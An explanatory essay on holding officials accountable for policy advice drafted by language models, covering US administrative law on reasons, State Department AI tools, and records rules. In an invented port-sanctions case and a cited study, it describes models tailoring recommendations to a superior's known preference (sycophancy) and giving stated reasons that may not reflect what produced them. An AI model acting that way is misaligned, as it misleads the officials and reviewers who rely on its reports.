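# Reason-giving and record-keeping for accountability over AI-generated policy advice

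## How advisers are made to answer after the fact

Accountability for policy advice means that advisers, and the officials who act on their advice, have to explain afterwards what they recommended and why. Governments rely mainly on three methods. They require advisers to give reasons, they keep records, and when a policy fails badly enough they hold an after-action inquiry into who advised what, on what information and why. These methods developed around human advisers, whom an investigator can question in person.

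Since 2024, many US officials have also had access to a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Official descriptions mostly cover search and drafting, but the same software can also process a large set of diplomatic reports and produce a recommendation with reasons. It is hard to say whether those reasons and a saved copy of the exchange can provide the same accountability as they do for a human adviser, because nobody can directly read the process that produced the model's advice.

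### What accountability consists of

*Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), by the Dutch public administration scholar Mark Bovens, defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has an obligation to explain and justify their conduct, the forum can ask questions and judge the answers, and the actor may face consequences. People often use the word more loosely, as a synonym for good government, and Bovens compared it to "a dustbin filled with good intentions". His narrower definition can be checked against actual cases.

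Bovens breaks this into seven elements, the first of which is a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor can be an official or a whole organisation. The forum, or reviewing body, can be a person, such as a superior or a journalist, or an institution, such as a parliament, a court or an audit office. The actor must feel obliged to come forward, whether the obligation is formal, as when a committee compels testimony, or informal, as with a press briefing. The actor must explain and justify its conduct to that particular body, so propaganda doesn't count. The conduct can be anything from bookkeeping to the content of a policy. The reviewing body must then be able to ask whether the information is adequate and whether the conduct was legitimate, and to pass judgement.

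Scholars disagree about the last element, consequences. Some think that reporting, justifying and debating are enough. Bovens sides with those who also require the possibility of sanctions, since without it the actor is only passing on information. Sanctions need only be possible, and many reviews end well for the actor. He prefers the word "consequences" to "sanctions" because ombudsmen in many countries get results without the power to punish anyone, and because publicity alone can wreck a career. His example is Edith Cresson, a former European commissioner whose public image was ruined as she went before a Belgian court and the European Court of Justice over allegations of nepotism.

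The disagreement matters more for AI than it did for European commissioners. A chatbot will answer any number of questions about its own advice, and on the looser view that could start to look like accountability. It falls well short on Bovens's view, because the model has no obligation, no post to lose and no career that bad publicity could end. The actors in a case about AI-written advice are therefore people and organisations, including the official who questioned the model, the agency that supplied the model and, above all, the adopting official, who accepts a recommendation and either acts on it or passes it to superiors as their own.

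Bovens also separates accountability from transparency and control, which people confuse with it. An agency that published every exchange its staff had with a chatbot would be transparent, but it would not yet have accounted for anything, because no particular body has to examine the files. Control is broader than accountability because it includes orders and budgets that steer conduct in advance. Accountability concerns past conduct, but it also has an effect beforehand, because officials who expect questions adjust what they do. When an AI model is involved, that effect has to work through the people around the model.

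Officials usually answer to several reviewing bodies at once. Bovens counts at least five kinds of accountability (political, legal, administrative, professional and social), and the bodies responsible for each want different information and apply different standards. A court will ask whether a sanctions decision was lawful, while a congressional committee may care more about whether it was wise. Reviewing bodies also face what Bovens calls the problem of many hands: so many people handle a policy that outsiders cannot tell who contributed what. They can hold the organisation to account as a unit, or its head, or any one member for what the whole organisation did, or each official for their own part. Bovens thinks the last option is the fairest, but it is also the most demanding because somebody has to establish what each person did.

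### How reasons, records and inquiries depend on each other

Suppose an adviser tells a minister to suspend aid to a government after a coup, without giving a reason. If the policy fails, a reviewing body can judge the advice only by its outcome, which depends on luck as well as judgement. Suppose instead that the adviser had written that the army would back down within three months because it could not pay its troops without the money. This stated rationale commits the adviser to two claims that someone can check, namely that the army needed the aid to pay its troops and that it would back down within three months.

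Checking the claim is useful only if the adviser can't change it later. People tend to remember their own bad advice as better than it was, and an adviser who left no written record can offer a post hoc reason, a justification that first appears after the decision it defends. A dated memo prevents this, or at least makes it visible. The inquiry then compares the memo with what happened. It may find that the army had other income, that two embassy reports had mentioned it, and that the adviser had read both. The adviser might be reprimanded or lose a promotion, and that prospect gives the next adviser a motive to read the embassy reports.

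Records, reasons, review and possible consequences are each much less useful without the others. If the reasons aren't recorded, the adviser can revise them later, and a record that omits them shows only that someone made a decision. If nobody reads the record, or nobody can face consequences for what it shows, the process provides only transparency, which Bovens distinguishes from accountability.

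The arrangement also depends on the seldom-stated assumption that the written reasons have something to do with why the adviser made the recommendation. This assumption holds imperfectly for human advisers, and judging whether it holds for a language model requires examining how the model generates its text.

### How a language model produces advice

The State Department's manual (2023) defines generative AI as techniques that produce new text, images or video by using training data as a pattern and an outside input, such as a user's question, as a prompt.

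The software cuts the prompt into short pieces of text, called tokens, and turns each one into a list of numbers. A large network of arithmetic operations, governed by billions of adjustable values called weights, uses these lists to calculate a probability for every token that could come next. The program picks one, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text and runs the whole calculation again. A two-page memo takes perhaps a thousand rounds. The program doesn't look up a stored opinion on sanctions during this process. Because of the randomness, the same prompt can produce two different memos.

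In training, developers first adjust the model's weights to make it better at predicting the next token across an enormous body of text, then adjust them further so that its output resembles answers that people rate as useful. What the model "knows" about ports or sanctions is spread across those weights, with no record of where it came from. In its generative AI policy, the Department of the Interior (2026) tells staff that responses reflect the training data, which can carry subtle biases that are hard to detect and remove. The department requires a human to check the output for accuracy.

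Many current models also write a chain of thought, which is text that works through the problem before the final answer. Developers encourage this because it improves results on difficult tasks, and users may see all of it, a summary or nothing. The model generates the chain of thought one token at a time, as it does the answer, and the chain then becomes part of the input for the answer, so it can influence the recommendation. But it does not include the arithmetic that produces each token. Researchers have to test whether a given chain of thought is faithful, meaning that it reports the factors that produced the recommendation.

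Secrecy explains only a small part of why AI-generated advice is opaque. A developer who holds a model's weights can print all of them, along with every intermediate value behind a given word, but nobody can yet translate those billions of numbers into a complete account of why the text favored one option over another. Researchers in interpretability, the field that attempts this, have worked out how parts of some models work, but they are far from being able to explain a policy memo. A government department that rents a commercial model often doesn't even hold the weights.

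### Where governments use models for policy work

The State Department produced an average of 6,300 cables a day in 2023, according to the Technology Modernization Fund's *How the State Department Is Putting Generative AI to Work*. Cables are the formal written reports that diplomats send from their posts. The fund, which finances federal technology projects, spent $18.2 million on the department's generative AI and says the resulting tool helps with research and drafting. The tool, StateChat, is an internal chatbot that handles sensitive but not classified information, according to Nextgov's *State department releases playbook for generative AI* (2026). By June 2026 it had over 62,000 users and had reached 98% of US diplomatic posts, according to the trade publication MeriTalk, which cited the department's playbook.

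Those figures measure access to the tool. In a survey about its benefits from August and September 2025, 90% of regular users reported saving time. ExecutiveGov, another trade outlet, notes that the 2,706 usable responses came from volunteers and that the department itself considers statistical inference inappropriate. Some regular users who saved no time attributed this to the time they spent verifying the output.

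Older uses were narrower still. An inventory the State Department (2025) had published by January of that year lists models that process cables without giving policy advice, by extracting names and keywords, gauging tone and suggesting addressees.

The department's ambitions now go further. In its data and AI strategy of September 2025, which MeriTalk quotes, the department promises "sophisticated research tools that uncover actionable intelligence from massive datasets" and AI agents for administrative workflows, crisis response and oversight of foreign assistance. In MeriTalk's *State CIO Kelly Fletcher*, the department's chief information officer describes two aims, cutting administrative toil and helping to advance diplomacy. For the second, she cites a tool that shows diplomats how other countries have voted alongside the United States in international bodies, and where engagement might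 be productive. She also says the department has rolled out generative AI at the classified level. Analysis of voting patterns is close to advice, though a diplomat still has to draw the conclusion.

There is little evidence of AI models drafting the recommendation itself, and the best of it is an anecdote. In *Leading from the Edge*, an article for The Foreign Service Journal, Paul Kruchoski (2026) describes an officer who used three AI systems to analyse reactions to a major policy speech, synthesise cable traffic and draft strategic recommendations, finishing several days of work in an afternoon. Kruchoski spent 16 years at the department and now works for a consultancy that helps organisations adopt such technology, so he has some interest in the story. He also writes that these tools are not for high-stakes use, and that staff turn to commercial tools outside the department's systems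 when official ones are slow to arrive. Slunkin (2025), in *AI-Powered Diplomacy*, likewise expected AI to remain a tool used by diplomats in the short term.

The Defense Department, which now calls itself the War Department, is more direct about the purpose. Its version of ChatGPT is for "planning, policy, logistics and administrative tasks", according to ExecutiveGov's *War Department Adds OpenAI, Starshield AI Tools to GenAI.mil*, and more than 1.7 million people had used the platform that hosts it within nine months of launch. "Policy" could cover tasks ranging from formatting a directive to weighing a deployment.

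The government's public inventory of AI uses shows that a great many officials could get policy advice from a model, but it gives very little indication of how many do. The 2025 edition has 3,611 entries from 56 agencies, up from 1,757 a year earlier, according to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). FedScoop reports that science is the most common category, followed by administration, IT, law enforcement and health, and that agencies left the category blank for a significant portion of the entries. *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025), from OMB, the White House budget office, allows agencies to report their uses of off-the-shelf commercial products in consolidated form. If an officer asked a commercial chatbot what to recommend, the exchange would probably be covered by a bulk entry, if it was reported at all. The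 Defense Department is exempt from some of the reporting, which is why GAO, the audit office of Congress, left it out of its review of agency inventories.

### The port memo and the four questions

In an invented case, a State Department desk officer, who follows a particular country from Washington, is preparing a memo on a foreign port operator. The officer gives a model 14 cables and adds that the assistant secretary, who heads the bureau, leans toward sanctioning the operator. The model recommends sanctions and gives reasons. The officer edits the memo and sends it to the assistant secretary, who adopts it, and the policy fails six months later.

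A reviewing body that takes up the case will want to know four things:

1. Who recommended what?
2. On what information?
3. Was the reasoning sound, given what people knew at the time?
4. Why was it really recommended?

Holding advisers to account after the fact depends heavily on whether there is a log, an automatic record of the AI system's inputs and outputs, with times, settings and the model's version. US law separately requires agencies to keep some of this material. The discussion here assumes a complete log.

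An investigator can establish the exact wording of the model's recommendation from the AI system's log alone. But the officer edited that text, probably in a word processor that the log does not cover, so the investigator also needs the drafts to establish who recommended what. For example, if the model wrote "consider sanctions if the ownership reports prove accurate" and the memo on the assistant secretary's desk read "impose sanctions", the officer made that change.

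The log also gives a good account of the information behind the answer. It contains all 14 cables and the line about the assistant secretary, whereas a human adviser could not list everything they had read or overheard. But it omits the model's training data, which also shaped the answer, and the cables that the officer left out. The department produces thousands of cables a day, so choosing those 14 was itself a judgement.

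The log provides the material for judging whether the reasoning was sound, but someone who knows the region and sanctions has to make that judgment. That person has to read the cables as they stood on the day and disregard the later failure, since policies sometimes fail despite good reasoning or succeed despite poor reasoning.

The log does not show why the model recommended sanctions. The cables may have made a strong enough case that the model would have recommended them without the line about the assistant secretary. Or that line may have tipped the recommendation, and the reasons drawn from the cables may have had no effect on it. Both explanations are consistent with the prompt, memo and log. In the second case, the stated rationale would serve as a pretext, a stated reason that hides the real one, even if nobody meant to hide anything.

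Human advisers feel this pull too. In a 2026 survey by the union of US career diplomats, respondents described pressure to align their reporting with the administration's political views, and 74% put political interference among the three most urgent issues facing the service, according to CBS News' *Shrinking of diplomatic ranks has weakened U.S. overseas influence, report says* (2026). About one in six of the 6,400 members surveyed responded, so the percentage can't be applied to the whole service. A department spokeswoman dismissed the findings as the work of "disgruntled employees". Still, those diplomats could report the pressure because they remembered it. Asking the model why it favoured sanctions makes it generate new text from the question and whatever transcript the investigator pastes in. An investigator who still has access to the same version of the model would do better to delete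 the line about the assistant secretary, run the 14 cables through again several times, and see how often the recommendation changes.

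## Requiring reasons for a recommendation

An agency can require a written statement of reasons as soon as it receives a recommendation, whereas an investigator can rerun the model only after a policy has failed. US law already requires such a statement for many government decisions. Judges and legislators designed that requirement for officials who have to work out their reasons before they can write them down, but a language model can now write the statement without anyone having worked out the reasons.

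### What reasons are for

Ashley Deeks, in *Secret Reason-Giving* (2020), collects the main arguments for requiring officials to give reasons for their decisions. An official who must write out a justification tends to deliberate longer, consult experts and imagine having to defend the choice. The requirement also deters abuse, because some motives are hard to defend once written down. Most officials would balk, she writes, at a secret presidential decision to invade an oil-rich country if its only justification was to make the president rich. Reasons also constrain later decisions. If the chairman of the Joint Chiefs explains why he released one detainee, his colleagues will expect the same treatment for the next similar detainee and ask questions if it doesn't happen. Giving reasons also lets a superior or a court review the grounds for a decision as well as its result.

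Several of these benefits come from the effort of writing. Deeks quotes the legal philosopher Frederick Schauer on judges who sometimes say that a ruling "won't write", meaning that their reasons don't hold up when they try to set them out in an opinion. An official who delegates the drafting to a language model may never get this useful warning, because the model will usually produce a presentable case for whichever option the user names.

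Sceptics doubt that giving reasons has much effect, even when humans write them. Legal realists, who think politics drives most decisions, regard the stated reasons as window-dressing. Psychologists have found that people defending their own opinions tend to ignore objections unless they expect to have to rebut them. Deeks also cites work by the psychologist Philip Tetlock showing that people who don't know what their audience thinks criticise their own arguments in advance, whereas people who do know tend to shift their reasons toward the audience's view. In the port case, the desk officer knew which way the assistant secretary leaned and told the model.

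### How courts hold agencies to their reasons

The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 governs how federal agencies make rules and how courts review them. It requires agencies to publish a "concise general statement" of a new rule's basis and purpose, and it allows courts to set aside agency action that is "arbitrary" or "capricious". The Supreme Court has supplied most of the detail about what these provisions require in practice.

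The ban on post hoc reasons predates the Act and comes from the Supreme Court's *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Chenery Corporation* (1943). The managers of a utility holding company had bought 12,407 of its preferred shares while the commission, which regulates financial markets, was considering their plans to reorganise the company. The commission found no fraud and accepted that they had paid a fair price, but it made them give up the shares at cost plus 4% interest, while other holders of the same shares received stock in the new company. It believed that existing court rulings on trustees' duties required this.

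The Court found that those rulings did not require this. The commission's lawyers then made a better argument, that long experience of reorganisations had taught the commission how much power managers have over the timing. The Court accepted that the commission might have acted on that ground, but it had not. The justices would judge its action by what it did, "not by what it might have done". Congress had entrusted this judgement to the commission, so a court could not make it for the commission.

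*The Constitutional Foundations of Chenery* (Stack, 2007) points out how unusual it is that courts uphold an agency's action only for the reasons the agency gave when it acted. Courts regularly uphold statutes for reasons that Congress never gave, and they uphold lower courts that reached the right result for the wrong reason.

The rule doesn't guarantee a different outcome. The commission took the case back, rewrote its reasoning and reached the same result, which the Supreme Court upheld in *SEC v. Chenery Corp* in 1947. Justice Hugo Black had complained in his 1943 dissent that the Court could make the commission "use more words" but that he could hardly see what they would add. His complaint has more force now that extra words take almost no effort to produce. Still, the rule catches one obvious misuse of a language model. If the department asked a chatbot to write the best case for the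 sanctions six months after the port decision, the result would be a post hoc reason, however good the argument.

An agency's decision can also fail because its reasons are poor, even if it gave them on time. The Supreme Court case *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983) concerned the federal road safety agency's order that carmakers install either airbags or automatic seatbelts, which fasten themselves around the passenger. In 1977 the agency estimated that these devices could prevent about 12,000 deaths a year, but in 1981, under a new administration, it cancelled the order. By then, carmakers planned to put automatic belts in about 99% of new cars, and owners could easily detach most of those belts permanently. The agency concluded that it could no longer predict that the order would increase seatbelt use, and that the $1 billion cost was therefore unreasonable.

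The justices sent the decision back because of two faults, which Pierce (2026) summarises. The agency had ignored the alternative of requiring airbags instead of cancelling the order, and it had relied on a factual finding that the evidence contradicted. It had treated detachable automatic belts as if they were ordinary manual ones, although a passenger has to act to stop using an automatic belt and to start using a manual one.

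The Supreme Court said that an agency must examine the relevant data and show a "rational connection between the facts found and the choice made". It said an agency fails if it relies on factors that Congress did not want it to consider, overlooks an important aspect of the problem, gives an explanation that contradicts the evidence, or gives one too implausible to be a difference of opinion or a product of expertise. Judges will tolerate an unclear explanation if they can follow the agency's reasoning, but they won't fill in missing steps.

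In a partial dissent joined by three other justices, Justice William Rehnquist wrote that a change of administration was a perfectly reasonable basis for an agency to reconsider a rule's costs and benefits. On that view, the assistant secretary's preference could be a legitimate reason to sanction the port operator, since setting priorities is part of a political appointee's job. But if the memo gave only reasons drawn from the cables, anyone reviewing the decision would not see that reason.

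The Supreme Court decided *Department of Homeland Security v. Regents of the University of California* (2020) by distinguishing between expanding on a reason and replacing it. DACA, a 2012 programme, had given a temporary, renewable reprieve from deportation and permission to work to about 700,000 people who came to the United States illegally as children. In 2017 the attorney general advised that the programme was unlawful, and the acting homeland security secretary, Elaine Duke, ended it on that basis. A lower court found her explanation inadequate. Nine months after her decision, her successor, Kirstjen Nielsen, issued a memo that added policy reasons.

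The department could have elaborated on Duke's reasons or made a new decision with new reasons. Nielsen left the old decision in place, so the Supreme Court limited her to elaborating. It found that her reasons bore little relationship to Duke's and disregarded most of them as post hoc. Duke's reasons fell short because she had not considered keeping the reprieve while ending the work permits, or what would happen to people who had relied on the programme. According to the Federalist Society, a conservative legal group, Justice Brett Kavanaugh thought the Nielsen memo explained the decision reasonably and that the Court should have accepted it.

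Pretext is rarer in the case law because it is harder to prove. *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019) concerned Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross's decision to ask about citizenship on the 2020 census. Ross said the Justice Department had requested the data to help it enforce the Voting Rights Act, which protects minority voters. Internal documents showed that Ross had begun exploring the question soon after taking office, that his staff had looked for another department to request it, and that the Justice Department asked only after Commerce had approached it.

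The Supreme Court held that the evidence before Ross could support adding the question, but a different five-to-four majority sent the decision back because the voting rights explanation appeared to be contrived. Chief Justice John Roberts, who wrote the opinion, acknowledged that officials often have unstated reasons alongside their stated ones, and that this alone does not justify rejecting a decision. But in this case the mismatch between the evidence and the only reason given was too large to ignore. The challengers won because Ross's staff had left emails and memos showing how the request came about.

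### Why most foreign-policy advice escapes these rules

The Administrative Procedure Act exempts rulemaking from public notice and comment to the extent that the rule involves "a military or foreign affairs function of the United States". A similar exemption covers formal hearings. Neither exemption entirely prevents judicial review. A foreign company under US sanctions, for example, can sometimes sue, and judges will apply the usual test, though with considerable deference and often on a partly classified record.

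Other limits matter more for advice. Courts review final agency action, and a memo recommending sanctions isn't final because a superior can reject it. Many foreign-policy decisions also give nobody a legal claim. If the United States suspends aid after a coup or changes its vote at the United Nations, for example, there may be no one who can bring a case.

Decisions by the president fall outside the Act for a different reason. In *Franklin v. Massachusetts* (1992), the Supreme Court held that the president is not an "agency" under the Act. The Commerce Department had counted federal employees serving overseas, most of them in the military, as residents of their home states in the 1990 census. Massachusetts lost a House seat as a result and sued. The Court also held that the department's report was not final, because the president still had to send the figures to Congress. Courts can still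 hear a claim that the president has violated the Constitution, but they can't ask whether his reasons satisfy the *State Farm* test. An adviser whose recommendation goes to the president therefore has little reason to expect a judge to read it.

A court might hear the port operator's case if the sanctions blocked its property in the United States. Even then, judges would mainly examine the department's stated grounds for the sanctions and the evidence behind them. The government usually withholds internal recommendations because they are part of its deliberations, so the judge might never see the memo that the model helped to write.

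### Reasons inside the executive branch

Officials nevertheless regularly write reasons for one another. Deeks describes the decision memo, in which lower-level offices recommend a policy to a senior official and argue for it. When offices disagree, they may send up a "split memo" that sets out each side's case. The senior official picks an option and sometimes writes comments in the margin, which guide the people who carry out the decision.

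One of her examples comes from the Rwandan genocide of 1994. Four State Department bureaus sent the secretary a classified memo asking him to let officials say publicly that acts of genocide had occurred. They argued that some of the acts against the Tutsi, as described by the department's intelligence bureau, met the legal standard in the Genocide Convention. A reader can check each step from the reported facts to the legal test to the recommendation, and outsiders can too because the memo later became public.

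Internal rules sometimes require such explanations. FBI agents who want to use a national security letter, a demand for records from a company such as a bank or phone provider, must justify it in writing. Guidance that President Obama approved in 2013 required officials to explain why a proposed strike on anyone other than an identified "high value" terrorist was necessary to achieve US policy objectives.

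Covert action has the strictest written requirement. Under federal law the president must sign a "finding" that the operation supports identifiable foreign-policy objectives and is important to national security. In an emergency the written finding can follow within 48 hours, but officials must make a record at the time of the decision. A finding cannot authorise an operation that has already taken place. Congress thus applied something like the *Chenery* rule to decisions that no court was likely to review. The CIA also prepares a supporting document with a section on the precise policy objectives, though Deeks could not determine whether Congress receives it.

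She argues that secret reasons still have an audience. Superiors want work they can defend, rival agencies look for flaws in it, and later administrations can read the files. Some officials apply what a former CIA lawyer called the "*Washington Post* test", asking how the public would react if the reasoning leaked.

Deeks claims only that secret reasons are better than none, and she acknowledges their weaknesses. The classified legal opinions that approved harsh interrogation after 2001 contained reasons, and officials relied on them for several years before a new head of the office that issued them withdrew them for their "unusual lack of care and sobriety". An official classifying a document can satisfy the duty to give a reason by citing "section 1.4(b)". The public also has little way to tell whether a secret justification matches the real basis for a decision. Even the limited benefit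 Deeks claims depends on recipients who are able and willing to object.

Intelligence agencies go further and specify what an argument must contain. Intelligence Community Directive 203, from 2015, requires analysts to keep their work independent of political considerations, describe the quality of their sources, state their uncertainty, consider alternatives, and separate reported information from their own assumptions and judgements. Its companion, Directive 206, requires citations that let a reader with the right clearance trace a statement to the report behind it. Both directives predate government use of language models, but they set standards for the finished product, so a paragraph would have to meet them whether an analyst or a model drafted it.

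The directives cover intelligence analysis, which is supposed to inform policy without recommending it, so they do not bind a desk officer who recommends sanctions. They would still make a good template for the port memo, and they would reveal a problem with it. The officer's prompt invited the model to adjust its assessment to suit a superior's known preference, and an analyst who did that would violate Directive 203.

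Citations let a reader check whether a cable supports a statement in the memo. Like the log, they don't show whether the cable influenced the model's choice of sanctions.

### Justification and explanation

A statement of reasons can justify a decision, by giving reasons that support it, or explain the decision, by identifying what caused it. People use "why" to ask for both, and in honest and competent advice the two answers are largely the same.

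The reasons that explain a recommendation can also differ from the reasons that justify it. In the port case, strong evidence in the cables would justify sanctions even if the line about the assistant secretary had made the difference to the recommendation. An adviser who recommended sanctions because of a rumour may sincerely say so, which would accurately explain the advice without justifying it.

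The justices applied both tests in the census case. They thought Ross could reasonably have added the question on the evidence alone, but they rejected his decision because the reason he gave did not explain it. In most cases, courts never examine whether the stated reason explains the decision. Under *State Farm*, they test justification by comparing the agency's reasoning with the evidence. Under *Chenery* and *Regents*, they test whether the agency relied on a reason when it acted, and judges normally settle this by reading what the agency wrote at the time rather than by investigating what caused the decision.

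Courts have been reluctant to look beyond that text since *United States v. Morgan* (1941). Livestock agents in Kansas City challenged an order by the secretary of agriculture that limited their fees, and the trial court let them question him about how he had studied the record and consulted his staff. The Supreme Court said this should never have happened and compared the secretary to a judge, whom nobody may cross-examine about how he reached a verdict. Later cases allow an exception when challengers make a strong showing of bad faith or improper behaviour, and the census challengers made that showing only with the help of documents.

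Under *Morgan*, courts protect officials from intrusive questioning and presume that they have done their job properly. That presumption has some basis for a secretary who took an oath and can lose office, but it has no obvious application to a language model. There is also no need to protect a model's dignity. Even so, a court has no particular reason to examine the model, because the decision under review belongs to the official.

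### Whether an official can adopt a model's reasons

AI-written reasons seem good enough if they support the decision and the official adopts and gives them when making it. Officials have always signed text that others drafted, and courts rarely ask who wrote it.

Jones and Ünel, in *Do Large Language Models Dream of the Administrative Procedure Act?*, largely support this as a prediction about the courts. They write that nothing in the Act prohibits computational tools, and that agencies already hire contractors to read and summarise public comments. If an agency bases a rule on evidence, answers the significant comments and explains the rule coherently, judges are unlikely to examine how it used AI, unless something outside the rule suggests that it relied on AI too heavily. A rule that ignores key evidence will fail in court whether or not AI helped write it.

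Jones and Ünel think the use of AI carries risks. A staff member who asks a model to justify a proposed standard may be unable to confirm that the justification reflects how the model arrived at the standard. Models also tend to agree with their users' assumptions even when those are wrong, which is known as sycophancy. And a judge who already doubts an agency's reasons may doubt them more on learning that a model produced them. Jones and Ünel suggest that an agency's decision will be easier to defend if the model sets out three options with the advantages and disadvantages of each, and the agency then chooses, than if the model proposes one standard and the agency adopts it without further explanation.

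Under an earlier *Morgan* decision, from 1936, adoption requires more than a signature. The livestock agents alleged that the secretary had neither read the evidence nor heard their arguments, and had relied on conversations with his staff. The Supreme Court held that this, if true, would make his order invalid, because the statute gave the agents a right to a full hearing. "The one who decides must hear", wrote Chief Justice Charles Evans Hughes. Subordinates could take, sift and analyse the evidence, but the person making the decision still had to consider and weigh the evidence that was supposed to justify it.

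The rule applied to a statutory hearing, so it doesn't bind an assistant secretary reading a memo about a port, but it is still a good test of what adoption should mean. If the desk officer has read the 14 cables, compared them with the model's argument and found it sound, the officer can defend the reasons under questioning. If the officer has read only the model's output, and the assistant secretary only the memo, then an official has put their name to the reasons but no accountable person has weighed the evidence.

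Pasquale (2025), in *Reason-Giving Without Reasoners?*, fears that governments are moving toward the second arrangement. He discusses a plan in Nevada to have a Google AI service draft rulings on disputed unemployment benefits from hearing transcripts and documents. A human referee would review each draft and sign or correct it. The state hoped to cut the time for a ruling from three hours to five minutes, which leaves hardly any time to read a transcript. A mistake could also be hard to undo, because the court that hears a further appeal can't substitute its own judgement for the referee's. Pasquale accepts automation for simple, low-stakes matters such as fishing licences if people can appeal to a human.

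He responds to the comparison with human drafters by saying that a clerk applies legal reasoning to a world the clerk has experienced, whereas a model predicts words. This objection is weaker when the question is whether the reasons are good, because a reviewer can check an argument without knowing what its author experienced. He argues more convincingly that some decisions would require the official to think them through even if a model drafted as well as any clerk.

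Australian law comes closest to requiring this. In *Tickner v Chapman*, a dispute over a bridge and land that Aboriginal women held sacred, a minister had a statutory duty to consider the submissions he received but relied on a summary. The judges held that staff could help him find the facts and arguments, but he had to assess their worth himself. Pasquale concedes that no minister can read everything (one later case involved more than 700 pages of submissions) and would accept careful attention to the core arguments.

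He acknowledges that similar American cases concentrate on explanation in the ordinary sense of giving reasons, but notes that *State Farm* requires an agency to "articulate" its reasons, a word he takes to imply thought. That word is weak support for his argument, because an agency can articulate reasons that a contractor drafted, and US courts have generally allowed this. The 1936 *Morgan* rule gives him a firmer basis, but the 1941 decision makes a breach very hard to prove. He also discusses a proposal for "thoughtfulness audits", spot checks on whether officials really considered a matter, and its author's concerns that they would be hard to design and would cost money.

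An official can make AI-written reasons into a proper justification by checking them against the evidence and being prepared to answer for them, but this does not turn them into an explanation of why the model recommended what it did. An official who only signs them loses most of the benefits Deeks describes, because nobody has spent the extra time deliberating.

What caused a model to make a recommendation matters less once a careful official has checked its argument, but it still matters because the model framed that argument. If the model left out a milder option because the prompt mentioned the assistant secretary's preference, an official could verify every sentence, find no errors, and still miss the omission. The Supreme Court ruled against an agency for this type of gap in *State Farm*. Finding such a gap requires reading the source material, because a polished memo gives no sign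 of what is missing from it.

### What the port memo should contain

No statute prescribes a form for the desk officer's reasons. The court cases and the intelligence directives nevertheless point to the same few contents, and a sufficient statement, dated before the decision, would include:

- the recommended action, the main alternatives (including doing nothing) and why the officer rejected them
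- each important fact, with the cable that reports it and how reliable the source is
- the evidence against the recommendation and the officer's answer to it
- the assumptions that connect the facts to the action, with a prediction that someone can later check
- any policy preference that counted as a reason, and whose it was
- what the model drafted, what material and instructions it received, and which cables the officer read in full

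"The operator poses a security risk and sanctions would protect US interests" would not be enough. It could apply to almost any port operator, and an inquiry would have nothing to compare with later events. An inquiry could check every part of a better version, which might state that two of the cables report a hostile navy's ownership of 40% of the operator through a holding company, that a third cable disputes this, and that the officer trusts the first two because the embassy had seen the share register. It might add that a private warning had already failed, and that the officer expects sanctions to make the navy sell its stake within six months.

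The entry on policy preferences would change the memo most. The officer could write that the assistant secretary favours sanctions as part of a tougher regional policy, and that the cables alone would support either sanctions or a formal warning. The assistant secretary would then know that the evidence had not settled the matter. If the officer believes the cables are enough to justify the recommendation without that preference, the officer can say so in the memo as a personal judgement.

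The officer can truthfully write that the model cited the ownership reports, that the cables support them, and that the officer recommends sanctions on that basis. The officer should not write that the model recommended sanctions because of the reports, since its stated rationale may not be what produced the recommendation.

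## Deciding which prompts and outputs must be kept

An inquiry can compare the port memo's reasons with later events only if the department still has the memo. Federal law clearly requires the State Department to keep the version the assistant secretary adopted. The law is much less clear about the desk officer's prompt and the model's answer, and the department may be able to delete both as soon as the memo is finished. Advice to the president that passes through the National Security Council falls under a different statute, which the Justice Department declared unconstitutional in April 2026.

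### The duties to document and to preserve

The Federal Records Act of 1950 requires agencies to adequately document their policies, decisions and essential transactions, and to preserve the resulting records. An official breaks the duty to document by settling a sanctions case over the phone and writing nothing down, and breaks the duty to preserve by deleting the only copy of a memo.

Under National Archives rules, an agency's records must cover the "formulation and execution of basic policies and decisions", including decisions made orally, and must allow proper scrutiny by Congress. "Formulation" covers how a policy took shape, so a file containing only the final sanctions order would be inadequate. But officials have never had to record every conversation behind a decision, and the word "adequate" leaves agencies considerable discretion.

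The Act defines a federal record as recorded information, in any format, that an agency has made or received under federal law or in the course of public business. The information must also be preserved by the agency, or be "appropriate for preservation", as evidence of the agency's activities or because of what it contains. The first condition alone would cover nearly everything an official types at work, so most hard cases depend on the second. Extra copies that people keep only for convenience don't count as records.

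An agency can destroy a record only under a records schedule, which sets how long it must keep each type of record. The National Archives approves these schedules. Some apply to one agency, while General Records Schedules apply across the government. An agency needs no schedule to throw away material that isn't a record, so the definition of a record affects which prompts and outputs it must keep.

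### The National Archives' rules for AI

On 21 August 2026 William Fischer, the government's acting chief records officer, sent agencies the National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials*. It covers common uses such as research, summarising documents and drafting. The Archives' starting point is that using an AI platform "does not, in and of itself, result in the creation of federal records". An agency has to look at what it did with the material, including whether it:

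- used the material in official business
- relied on it in making a decision
- circulated it to other people
- integrated it into the agency's systems
- controlled it
- has to keep it to meet a business or legal obligation

The Archives doesn't rank these factors or specify how many must be present, and it leaves the decision mainly to each agency.

It illustrates them with two scenarios. In the first, an employee exploring topics for a white paper asks an AI platform some questions and switches on its audit trail, a saved history of queries and results, in case she needs to look back. The focus of her assignment then changes, and she never uses the answers, shows them to colleagues or saves them in an agency system, so they are probably not records. In the second, an agency keeps an audit trail of everything its employees do on its AI platform. Its security staff suspect one employee of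 misusing resources, so they extract that person's history and use it in an investigation. The extracted history becomes a federal record.

Both scenarios are fairly easy to decide. The employee in the white paper case used none of the model's output, but the port officer used the model's answer to write advice for a senior official. The Archives would probably treat the officer's material as a record, though it gives no example of a policy recommendation.

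Its treatment of audit trails could make later investigations harder. According to the Archives, an audit trail doesn't become a record merely because an agency retains it in the AI system, but it does if, for example, the agency captures it for an investigation. If the port policy fails after six months and the department deleted the trail after three, investigators won't have the trail, and the department may have broken no records law. Other rules might have required the department to keep it, such as the duty to preserve evidence for a lawsuit, which the Archives expressly leaves out of its guidance.

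The Archives also says that an agency has not necessarily "received" text on a vendor's platform, "such as ChatGPT or Claude", unless someone downloads it or otherwise captures it in an agency system and uses it for official purposes. That reasoning fits the model's answer better than the prompt, because the officer wrote the prompt and the Archives counts whatever employees create in the course of their official duties as "made" by the agency. Whether the prompt is a record therefore shouldn't depend on where it is stored, although the storage location may well determine whether the department can find it.

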